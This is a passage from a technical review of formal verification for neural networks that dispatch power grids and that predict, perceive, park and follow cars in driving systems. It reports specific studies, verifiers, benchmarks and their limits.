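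Power-balance constraints need a different method, because α,β-CROWN had no way to restrict its search to flows that satisfy the grid's equations. Chevalier and colleagues moved these equations into the objective, a technique called duality. Suppose you want the smallest possible z, where z lies between 0 and 10 and must equal a network output y that lies between 2 and 5. Instead of enforcing z = y, you can let the two vary separately and minimise

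z + λ(y − z)

for some number λ. Whenever y = z, the added term is zero, so this minimum can never be higher than the true one. With λ = 0.5 it is 1, a valid but weak bound. With λ = 1, z cancels out and the minimum is 2, which is exact. A verifier can search for a good λ with the same gradient steps that it uses to tighten its other bounds.

There is much less evidence for this second method. The test used a four-bus grid and a network of four ReLUs, and checked N-1 limits at six line ratings. Without branching, the bound proved safety in two cases and was inconclusive in the other four, although Gurobi confirmed that all six were safe. The method was not yet part of α,β-CROWN.

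### Power networks and voltage networks

The AC problem is harder to verify because its equations multiply voltages together. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) notes that these products tend to make verification incomplete. Chevalier and colleagues report that an earlier exact approach to AC networks took up to five hours even for small grids. The yearly verification competition now includes an AC benchmark, ml4acopf, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

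*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, by Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt so far. It compares two designs on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Both take the active and reactive demand at every load as input.

The neural network predicts each generator's active power and voltage. A conventional solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state, which guarantees that supply matches demand. The solver repeats its calculation until the answer converges, so there is no fixed formula for the verifier to analyze. The verifier can therefore check the limits on the generator settings but not those on line flows or on voltages elsewhere.

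The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus as a complex number. Explicit formulas then give the currents, line flows and generator outputs, and the verifier can handle all of them. This design also runs 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional OPF solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network.

The disadvantage is that the predicted voltages may not match the actual demand. A generator can change its output to absorb the difference, but a bus with only a load has nothing to adjust. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the whole grid. Their final voltage network for the 793-bus grid exceeds this limit, with mismatches of 1.3% for active power and 2.5% for reactive power. Errors at different buses can also cancel in the total. At individual loads on that grid, the average mismatch was about 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power.

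### Training on the verifier's bounds

Ordinary training penalises violations only at the sampled demands. Giraud and colleagues added a penalty for the largest violation that linear bounds allow anywhere in the input region. They used the fastest version of these bounds, without branching, because they had to recompute them throughout training. An earlier method used MILP solving for this purpose, but it was too slow for large networks.

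The method bounds a product by enclosing it between flat surfaces called McCormick envelopes. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, for example, then xy is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1, and at most x and at most y. The narrower the ranges of x and y, the tighter the enclosure. The researchers therefore trained the voltage network in stages. They started with ordinary training, added the penalties on voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data, and after 300 passes added the penalties on generator power, which depends on products of voltages and currents.

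Training time rose from 19.9 to 28.3 hours for the largest voltage network and barely changed for the power networks. Cost scores for the power networks stayed the same, at 96.9% to 99.8%. Scores for the voltage networks ranged from 95.8% to 98.8%, falling two points on the 300-bus grid and rising 1.4 points on the 793-bus grid.

### Searching for the worst case

α,β-CROWN answers yes-or-no questions, so the researchers found the worst-case violation by binary search. They keep a lower end L, which starts at zero, and an upper end U, which starts at a value high enough to be safe. At each step, they ask the verifier to prove that the violation never exceeds the midpoint.

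- If it succeeds, U moves down to the midpoint.
- If it finds a counterexample, L moves up to the violation at that input.
- If it times out, L moves up to the midpoint and U stays where it is.

The search stops when L and U are close enough or the total time runs out, and returns U.

Suppose the true worst case is 3 MW and the search starts with U = 16. The verifier proves a limit of 8 MW, so U becomes 8. It times out on 4 MW, so L becomes 4. It then proves 6 MW and times out on 5 MW. The search stops with L = 5 and U = 6. The true answer of 3 MW lies outside that interval because a timeout raises L without showing that the worst case exceeds it. U changes only after a proof, so the returned value is a sound upper bound, but it may be well above the exact worst case.

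The researchers allowed 100 seconds for each search on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. The table shows the results for generator active power in per-unit values (pu), where one pu is normally 100 MW on these model grids. "Before" means ordinary training, and "after" means training with the bounds.

| Grid | Network | Worst in tests, before | Worst in tests, after | Proven bound, before | Proven bound, after |
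|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | Power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 57-bus | Voltage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118-bus | Power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 118-bus | Voltage | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300-bus | Power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 300-bus | Voltage | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793-bus | Power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |
| 793-bus | Voltage | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

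The proven bounds fell in every row, but the worst violations in the tests hardly changed. On the two smaller grids, the voltage networks got slightly worse. A bound of 3,820 pu would be 382,000 MW, about 29 times the total load of the 793-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large bounds for ordinary networks mainly to loose estimates and short time limits. Much of the improvement may therefore come from networks that are easier to bound, and how far the true worst case fell can't be determined from the table. The bounds after training are still useful because they hold for every demand in the region.

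For the voltage networks, the bound on line-flow violations also fell, to zero on the 57-bus grid and by at least a factor of seven on the others. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 pu to 0.35 pu. The researchers describe this as the first complete verification of all operating constraints for large AC networks. "Verification" here means proving an upper bound on every violation. Most of those bounds are above zero.

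### What still stands between these networks and a control room

The remaining violations are too large for a real grid. Operators normally keep voltages within about 10% of their nominal value, so a bound that allows a voltage to be 35 percentage points outside its limits gives little assurance. Checking a smaller range of demand removed nearly all the violations for the power networks, but large ones remained for the voltage networks.

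An operator can clip a generator setting that is too high, which lowers it to the limit. In *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026) found that clipping removed all violations of the upper and lower limits they measured on a 118-bus grid, and raised the average cost gap only from 0.052% to 0.069%. But clipping doesn't ensure that supply meets demand. In the two-generator example, cutting A back to 100 MW leaves 4 MW of demand unmet. The networks in the study had only 50 neurons per layer, against 472 in the networks they were compared with. Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues argue that this should make verification easier, but they did not run a verifier.

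The mismatch with demand also means that a proof about a voltage network's predictions may not hold for the real grid. If an operator applied the predicted generator settings, the grid would settle at voltages that satisfy the actual demand, and these could differ from the predicted ones. A line could then be overloaded even though the verifier had proved that its predicted flow was within the limit. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power* (2026) searches for inputs that cause this kind of error, where the network predicts a value within a limit but the true power flow violates it by at least a chosen margin.

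Grids also change their layout when lines fail or go out for maintenance. Giraud and colleagues check one fixed layout per grid and leave out N-1 security and limits on how quickly generators can change output. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) handles outages by removing the failed line from a DC problem and using a network to correct the solution. The method works on a 9,241-bus grid, but some violations remain, mainly of generators' reactive-power limits. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) computes certified bounds separately for each line outage, but its network predicts the grid's state rather than choosing generator outputs.

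Operators may also care more about how many customers would lose power than about a broken limit. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied networks that choose which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. They searched for the inputs that would force the grid to cut the most demand, even after operators had adjusted the generators as well as they could. Their search always found worse cases than random sampling, but it gives only a lower bound on the damage, so it can show that a network is dangerous but not that it is safe.

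Ideally, an operator would have both upper and lower bounds on a reported violation, to know how much of it is real. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) combine a search for bad inputs with proven bounds and narrow the gap between the two. They tested the method on image classifiers, not on power grids, where they say neural networks have been slow to catch on.

All of the dispatch networks here are at the first stage of use, trained for studies on model grids. The AI tools now reaching control rooms do other jobs. California's grid operator has added generative AI to its outage management system, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, and EPRI offers a tool that helps operators sort through alarms (EPRI, 2026).

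## Highway motion prediction and camera perception in cars

The networks that set generator outputs take inputs with a known meaning, such as the demand at a bus. Some driving networks do too, because other software measures the positions and speeds of nearby cars for them. Researchers verified small driving networks of this kind in 2017. Other driving networks take camera images, where no single input represents "a car on the left" or "fog", so researchers first had to find a way to state the property they wanted to verify.

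### A highway motion predictor

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues verified networks that suggest how a car on a highway should move. The networks take 84 inputs describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road, and they output a probability distribution over the car's sideways velocity and its acceleration.

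The property was that the mean suggested velocity to the left stays below a limit when there is a vehicle on the left. The presence of that vehicle is a constraint on the inputs, so the researchers could write the question as a MILP and search for the highest leftward velocity. They checked that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre, trained several networks on it, and ran the solver on a 12-core cloud machine.

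| Layers × nodes per layer | Highest leftward velocity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 4 × 60 | not found | timeout |

For the largest network, the solver ran out of time looking for the maximum velocity, but it proved in 11,060 seconds (about three hours) that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. Proving a fixed limit is easier than finding the maximum because the solver can discard every case whose upper bound is below the limit.

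The worst-case sideways speeds differ more than fourfold. A car 2.16 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.67 m to spare on each side. At 0.47 m/s it reaches the lane marking after 1.4 seconds, and at 2.11 m/s after 0.3 seconds. The researchers were surprised that some networks broke the safety property even though all were trained on the same data. The table gives an engineer a good reason to choose the 4 × 20 network, but the researchers don't report that anyone did, and the predictor drove only a simulated car.

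A limit on the mean is also a weak safety guarantee, because the mean can be low even when the network gives some probability to a fast sideways move. For example, if the network gives a 20% chance to moving left at 3 m/s and an 80% chance to staying in lane, the mean is only 0.6 m/s.

### Stating a property of an image

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense, because ideally they should match the labels a person would give. For example, nobody can write inequalities over pixel values that pick out exactly the images in which a road bends right.

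For some tasks, researchers can calculate the correct answer from geometry. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that estimates a camera's offset and viewing angle from its image. A model of the camera gives the image for every position, so the researchers know which answers are correct for each image. They divided the possible images into small tiles, enclosed each tile in a box, and bounded the network's error over each box. This let them prove that the output was correct to within a tolerance, not just stable. But the method needs a complete model of what the camera might see, which is hard to get for a public road.

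### Verifying the last layers of an Audi network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, found a way to verify part of a network that Audi had developed. The network, which acts as a standby system, uses camera images to predict the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. One of the researchers worked at Audi.

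Networks of this kind can have millions of neurons. Letting every pixel take any value doesn't help either, because the solver then always finds counterexamples that no camera would record, such as images without texture. The researchers therefore left the pixels and most of the layers out of the proof:

1. People label images according to whether the road bends right. The researchers train a small classifier to reproduce these labels from the neuron values in a late layer of the Audi network.
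2. They run the training images through the Audi network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer.
3. A MILP solver searches all combinations of values within those ranges for one that the classifier labels "bends right" and that makes the remaining layers steer far left.
4. In the car, a monitor checks for each new image whether the neuron values are still within the recorded ranges.

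If the solver finds no such combination, the network can't steer far left on any image that the classifier labels "bends right" and that keeps the neurons within their ranges. The proof covers every output the earlier layers could produce within those ranges, so it doesn't depend on how those layers work.

The ranges alone were often too loose, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. For example, two neurons might each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1 on a training image. The ranges alone would allow one neuron to be 1 while the other is 0, which never happens in the training data. If only combinations like this lead to a wrong output, adding the limit on the difference lets the proof succeed.

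The training images came from a section of Germany's A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Based on these images, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in that case. They suspect that the network is at fault rather than the method, but they don't report retraining the network.

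The proof also assumes that the classifier is always correct, so it doesn't cover images where the classifier misses a right bend. The guarantee therefore holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. If 20% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses 1% of those, γ is 0.2%.

For some properties, they couldn't train a useful classifier. Their classifier for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, which they attribute to the late layers keeping only information that affects the output. The method therefore could not express the 2017 property's condition, a vehicle alongside, for the Audi network. The failure also raises a concern about the network itself, because its suggestions may ignore vehicles in adjacent lanes.

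### When the monitor fires

When a neuron value leaves its range, the proof no longer applies to the current image, though the network may still be steering correctly. The network can also steer badly while every value is in range, because the proof rules out only one kind of mistake. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, suggests that the car respond to a warning by switching off some functions or driving more cautiously.

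A car can't do that very often. In tests on a laboratory race track, the best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of images, which would be one every 16 seconds at ten images a second. Cheng used interval arithmetic to calculate the values each monitored neuron could take if a training image changed slightly, and widened the neuron's range to include them. False alarms fell to 0.125%, or one every 80 seconds. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, although Cheng doesn't give the detection rates.

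Wider ranges also give the solver more combinations to rule out, so an earlier proof may no longer hold. The same happens when the monitor finds a real gap in the training data and engineers add the new values to the verified region. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid repeating the whole proof by checking whether the first layers still map the enlarged region into the set of values that the old proof covered at a later layer. If so, the rest of the old proof still applies.

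In a worked example, the old proof covers values of up to 12 at a neuron in the second layer. After the input region grows, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12.4, which exceeds that limit. An exact check of just the first two layers shows that the true maximum is 6.2, so the old proof still holds. On a one-tenth-scale car that followed lanes by camera, repeating the verification took as little as 0.16% of the original time. The two follow-up studies tested the approach on hardware, but they used a small test vehicle and did not use Audi's network.

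### Why pixel robustness says little about fog

Local robustness, which limits the change in each pixel to ε, avoids the problem of describing the road. However, fog changes many pixels by a large amount and in a pattern.

Suppose the asphalt has a brightness of 0.2 and a lane marking 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fog brightens the asphalt to 0.5. A region that includes the foggy image must let each pixel change by an ε of at least 0.3. But that region also includes an image where the asphalt rises to 0.5 and the marking falls to 0.5, which makes the marking disappear. No network could find the lane in that image, so failing on it isn't evidence of how the network handles fog. The network might pass with a much smaller ε, but the region would no longer contain the foggy image.

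Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about changes of viewpoint in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, and also say that pixel robustness cannot describe lens flare or snow. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) add in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that many real effects depend on only a few underlying quantities, whereas a pixel region lets thousands of values vary.

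Robustness around existing images can't show whether a network would recognise a kind of obstacle that none of them contain. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network's output should change rather than stay the same, just as a classifier's should when a power grid crosses its security boundary.

In *Lost in Fog* (2026), heavy simulated fog moved the path planned by a vision-language driving model by more than 5 m in at least a third of the test clips. The average error barely rose, so the average alone would not have revealed these shifts.

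### Verifying brightness, fog and camera angle

Recent studies describe a disturbance with a few numbers and verify the network over all values of those numbers. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an image generator that draws a road scene from eight numbers. They attached it to a steering network and verified the combined network with α,β-CROWN, which reduced the number of inputs from 5,120 pixels to eight. One property to verify was that the network steers left for every image in the region for left turns.

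They checked two steering networks, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, on scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. Nearly all successful checks took less than a second, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for checks on pixels, although the two methods cover different regions. Both networks satisfied all five properties on ordinary images. When brightness could vary by 20% either way, NvidiaNet did not keep its steering within the expected range on right turns. ResNet18 passed at 20% and 40%, but at 50% it violated the basic requirement to steer right on a right turn.

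These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang also assume, rather than prove, that the network steers almost the same way on a generated image as on the original.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, came closer to verifying fog itself. At points along two simulated roads, they recorded the same view in clear weather and in fog, and blended the two images:

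x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has a single unknown at each point, the strength s. The same approach covers night and low sun. An earlier attempt used a physical formula for fog. It gave realistic images, but the network reacted to them much more strongly than to the simulator's fog.

Ghalan and colleagues studied four steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. They divided the range of s into 16 pieces and computed linear bounds on the steering for each. The method doesn't split on ReLUs, but because there was only one input to divide, the bounds were tight enough to certify networks that drove well. Each case took a few minutes on a graphics processor, about as long as driving the same case in the simulator.

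A network passed the check if its average steering deviation along the route stayed below about 0.84°. At 20 mph, a constant error of that size would use up the car's 0.67 m margin in 1.85 seconds. On the highway, all six results for fog, night and low sun agreed with the simulated drives, but the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds to fit that road. On the other road, a city arterial, the network trained in all conditions kept the car in its lane in fog and at night but failed the check. It exceeded the limit only if the strength of the fog or darkness could vary along the route, and in the simulated drives the strength never varied.

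Ghalan and colleagues also argue that the method finds failures between the tested conditions. On the arterial, a car using a network trained only in clear weather left its lane in fog. The network's calculated deviation was 69% of the limit in full fog but 101% at s = 0.41. However, the test drives used full fog, so the result at s = 0.41 can't explain why the car left its lane. It seems more likely that the average misses some failures, for instance because left and right errors cancel out. A blend is also not always a realistic intermediate condition. For example, a camera at dusk doesn't see half daylight and half headlit night.

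Durand and colleagues tried to verify networks against camera movement. For a flat object such as a road sign, an exact formula gives the image after the camera turns or shifts. They bounded each pixel's value above and below with straight-line pieces and passed these bounds to a complete MILP verifier. On traffic-sign networks from the yearly verification competition, they certified no cases for turns of up to 5° or shifts of up to 1 m. The average verification time was 5,324 seconds, and 178 runs timed out. The bounds allow some images that no camera position would produce, so a failed check doesn't prove that a real change of view would fool the network.

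All the networks in these recent checks learned from simulated or public images, and such checks cannot yet handle larger perception networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, even the competition includes only simple networks with under a million parameters. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) still finds few studies that work directly with camera images.

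*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) measures how the perception network performs on recorded data for each environmental condition, rather than analysing the network's formula. It then bounds the probability that the whole system fails as conditions change. This method can handle much larger networks, but its guarantee is statistical and depends on how well the recorded data represent each condition. One test case was a simulated model race car with a laser scanner.

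## Automated parking and adaptive cruise control

Parking and cruise-control networks can take measured distances and speeds as input, so engineers can write safety conditions for them as inequalities, which is rarely possible with camera images. The difficulty is choosing inequalities that keep the car safe. One group wrote conditions for a parking agent by trial and error in a simulator. Another derived a condition for cruise control from the equations of motion, which gave a guarantee with no time limit.

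### A parking agent checked at three moments

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou to check a neural network that parks a simulated Audi e-tron. The network learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards and penalties. Five times a second, it receives 61 distances from a lidar, a laser scanner on the car's roof, and some signals from the car itself. Each decision uses the last five readings, so the network has more than 305 inputs. Its outputs are throttle, brake, steering and whether to reverse. It parks successfully in 96% of attempts.

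The researchers took one moment from each of three successful attempts. For each moment, they described two dangerous manoeuvres as ranges of outputs, both with the brake off. "Hard" steering means at least three quarters of the maximum angle.

| Scene | First forbidden output | Second forbidden output |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on both sides of the parking space | Forward, throttle at least 0.9, hard left | Forward, throttle at least 0.9, hard right |
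| A car behind | Reverse, throttle 0.05 to 0.5 | Reverse, throttle at least 0.75 |
| Two cars on the left | Forward, throttle at least 0.25, hard left | Reverse, throttle at least 0.25, hard right |

Marabou reported that the network produces none of the six. But each query fixed all the inputs at their recorded values, so running the network once per scene would have given the same answers. Bellotti and colleagues leave checks over a range of inputs, such as local robustness, to future work. They don't report the network's size or any run times, so it is hard to judge whether such a check would finish.

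The forbidden ranges also leave gaps. If the agent reversed towards the car behind with a throttle of 0.6, it would pass both checks for that scene.

The researchers then added random noise to the lidar distances, which the network receives on a scale from −1 to 1. Gaussian noise shifts every distance by a random amount, while pixel noise replaces some of the distances, as raindrops might. For each test, they drew 1,000 noisy inputs and passed them to Marabou one at a time. Between the two parked cars, Gaussian noise led to the forbidden left turn in 11% of cases. Above a noise level of about 0.6, this failure became rarer again because the network more often kept the car still.

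Bellotti and colleagues conclude that noise reduces safety slightly, and that a stationary car could hand control back to the driver. They argue that heavy penalties for collisions taught the network to move only when it was safe. That explanation may give the training too much credit, because strong noise pushes many inputs outside the range the network trained on, where the car might stand still only by chance. Sampling also can't rule out a dangerous scan. Even 1,000 random scans without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of such scans cause one.

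Two of the researchers work at Audi, but the network comes from a research project and drives a simulated car, so it is at the first stage of use.

### Deriving a condition from the car's motion

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from the physics instead. In its cruise-control problem, a car follows another driving at constant speed. The network receives the gap between the cars and their relative speed, and chooses an acceleration. Here, p is the gap, s is the closing speed, B is the strongest braking and T is the longest time between two decisions.

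With full braking, the gap shrinks by s²/(2B) before the cars stop approaching each other. The car can therefore still avoid a crash if

p > 0 and p ≥ s²/(2B).

These states form the safe region. A decision is acceptable if the car will still be in the safe region when the next decision is due. If the network chooses acceleration a, which is negative for braking, then after T seconds the gap is p − sT − aT²/2 and the closing speed is s + aT. The condition on the decision is therefore

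p − sT − aT²/2 > (s + aT)²/(2B).

Another clause covers decisions that make the gap smallest partway through the interval. Full braking is always acceptable because the remaining braking distance shrinks as fast as the gap does.

Teuber and colleagues set the maximum braking B to 100 and the time between decisions T to 0.1. Suppose the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25. Full braking needs a gap of 3.125, so the car is in the safe region. But if it holds its speed, the gap falls to 2.5 by the next decision, which is less than the 3.125 it still needs. To stay safe, the network has to brake at about 22 or more.

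The guarantee for unlimited time follows by induction. The car starts in the safe region, and any acceptable decision keeps it there until the next decision, when the same argument applies. Every state in the region has a gap above zero between the cars, so they never touch. Teuber and colleagues proved this for every controller that obeys the condition, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

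A verifier must then check that a particular network obeys the condition at every state in the safe region. This check involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the car through time. The researchers call this method VerSAILLE. If engineers retrain the network, they repeat only the network check and keep the proof about the car's motion.

The study's numbers are unrealistic for a road car. In metres and seconds, B = 100 means braking at about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. Full braking from a closing speed of 25 m/s would take about 3 m, compared with 39 m at a more realistic 8 m/s². The proof about the motion holds for other values of B and T, but a network for a real car would have to be trained and verified separately. The guarantee also assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed, and it applies only while the gap stays below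 100 and the relative speed below 200.

### Polynomial conditions and linear tools

The condition contains squared terms and joins several cases with "and" and "or", but fast network verifiers usually accept only linear conditions in a fixed form. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which breaks the polynomial problem into pieces that a linear tool can handle and then corrects for the approximation.

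Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight-line pieces. Between s = 20 and s = 30, for example, s² lies below the line 50s − 600. At s = 25, the line gives 650, but s² is 625. A straight-line version of the safe region would therefore require a gap of 3.25, although 3.125 is enough.

Mosaic then divides the inputs into non-overlapping tiles, each with its own list of forbidden outputs. The verifier checks the whole list at once, so it needs to analyse each tile only once. For cruise control, this left 20 queries, compared with about 2,400 possible combinations of linear conditions.

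The existing complete verifier nnenum then searches each tile. Proving the straight-line condition also proves the true one, but a violation of the straight-line condition may result only from the approximation. For instance, a decision that leads to a gap of 3.2 at a closing speed of 25 violates the straight-line condition but satisfies the true one.

To settle such cases, Mosaic takes the region around the counterexample in which every ReLU keeps its state. It substitutes the network's linear formula for that region into the original polynomial condition and passes the result to an SMT solver. This leaves only two unknowns, the gap and the relative speed. The solver either confirms the violation or discards it. In one run on the larger of the two main test networks, it discarded 1,889 regions. The whole method is complete because nnenum lists every region and the solver can in principle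 decide each one.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Mosaic, which took 87 seconds on that network. When Teuber and colleagues gave these solvers the whole problem at once, dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT had no answer after 12 hours, Mathematica ran out of memory, and Z3 returned "unknown" after eight and a half minutes.

### Unsafe decisions and retraining

The two networks had 128 and 256 ReLUs. Each check, including those on a retrained version of the larger network, took between 47 and 300 seconds on a laptop processor. Approximating the curves more closely did not reliably make the checks faster. For the larger network, the check took 87 seconds at the coarsest setting, 300 at the next and 139 at the finest.

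The larger network made unsafe decisions for about 3% of its inputs, and the tool listed every region where it did. In one simulated run, a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25 led to a crash. This is the state in the example above, where the network has to brake.

The researchers then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds of retraining, the tool proved that every decision was safe except in a small region with gaps below 0.08 and relative speeds near zero. The researchers suggest that a simple emergency-braking controller take over in that region.

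As with the nine-bus power grid, the researchers changed what they trained in response to the counterexamples, but here retraining led to a proof over almost the entire input range.

### A front car that can brake

On a real road, the front car may brake at any moment. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) extends the method to this case, using a public case study of highway driving in a single lane. The network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating.

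The safe region now depends on where both cars would stop. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the following car is guaranteed only 5 m/s² of braking. The front car needs 25 m to stop and the following car needs 40 m, so the gap must be more than 15 m even if the following car brakes immediately. If it doesn't, it needs extra room for the time until its next decision.

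The first network failed the check. The verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 counterexample regions. Prebet and colleagues started simulations from these regions and found 538 crashes with the simulator's usual front car, and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. In a separate test with a hard-braking front car, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs started from safe states. They attribute the problem to training in a simulator where front cars rarely brake hard.

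They trained a second, smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons, and made other cars brake hard much more often. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes with the usual front car and 8,713 with a braking one. This is strong evidence for checking a network exhaustively, since the ordinary test had suggested that it was safe.

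Neither network was proved safe, but the same condition can protect the car while it drives. A monitor checks each action against the condition and replaces unsafe actions with braking. In a test where the first network had crashed 996 times without the monitor, it had no crashes with it. When a car only has to avoid the one in front, braking is an obvious fallback, and a monitor is much easier to obtain than a network that is safe on its own. Prebet and colleagues think proofs about the network are needed more when no such fallback exists.

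The study also shows how a correct proof can fail to apply to a simulator. In the case study's original setup, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 instead of slowing the car directly. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore speed up when it "braked", because its new target would be 15. The researchers had to train new networks that controlled acceleration directly before the proof could apply.

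In another 221 simulated cases, the car crashed even with full braking, which the proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator moved the cars in coarse time steps. They disappeared with finer steps, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained.

### Enclosing every path for five seconds

Most tools for neural network controllers instead follow the closed loop forward in time and enclose every path the car could take. The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs a yearly friendly competition for such tools, and its problems include cruise control. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describe the same version of the cruise control problem.

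The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. At the start, the gap between the cars is 79 to 100 m, both cars travel at 30 to 32.2 m/s, and the front car begins to brake at about 2 m/s². The tools must prove that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. This minimum is about 52 m at the start.

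A tool first computes a set containing every acceleration the network could choose from the starting set. It then computes a set containing every position and speed the cars could reach in 0.1 seconds, and repeats both steps for 50 decisions. In 2026 all four participating tools proved the property. JuliaReach took 0.49 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.92 and CORA 3.18. immrax took 0.12 seconds, but under the assumption that the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025.

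The proof ends while both cars are still moving. After five seconds the front car has slowed only to about 23 m/s, and it would need about 16 seconds to stop. Extending the proof is difficult because each enclosure contains some states that the car can't reach, and the next step has to include them. If each step made the enclosure 5% too wide, it would be more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps. Sasaki and colleagues add that the competition's networks are fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

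Teuber and colleagues tried four such tools on their own cruise-control problem, using a starting set that covered only 0.009% of the states they had verified. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR reached no conclusion in any of the settings the researchers tried. VerSAILLE and Mosaic took 124 seconds to prove safety for the whole range of states and for unlimited driving time.

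That comparison favours the newer method, since the problem suits it and its developers chose the settings for the other tools. CORA and JuliaReach handle the competition's problem in seconds, and its physics is more realistic, with air drag and a delay before the car reaches the chosen acceleration. The competition also requires a comfortable following distance, while Teuber and colleagues rule out only a collision, so a gap of one centimetre at equal speeds would count as safe.

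Teuber and colleagues also tried to use NNV to prove that the car never leaves the safe region. NNV could not represent the region's curved boundary, so they left out a strip of states next to it. With one setting, the check passed the original network on part of the range, even though that network was known to cause crashes there. A wrong decision is most likely to matter in the states nearest the boundary, so a check that omits them gives little assurance.

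Newer work combines parts of both approaches. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to the competition's cruise-control problem, after replacing the continuous motion with fixed time steps. Such a proof covers only the simplified motion. The difference can matter, since coarse time steps caused crashes in the highway simulator. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) keeps the unlimited guarantee and links network verifiers to general theorem provers. One example is a car that must stay on the road.

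A guarantee with no time limit requires finding a safe region and proving that acceptable decisions keep the car inside it. For two cars in one lane, the braking distance defines that region. Parking is harder because the car turns, reverses and passes obstacles on several sides, and the conditions that Bellotti and colleagues chose do not describe such a region. For a parking agent, enclosing every possible path over the few seconds of a manoeuvre may be more practical, provided that the tools can handle several hundred inputs.

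## Choosing among navigation policies for a mobile robot

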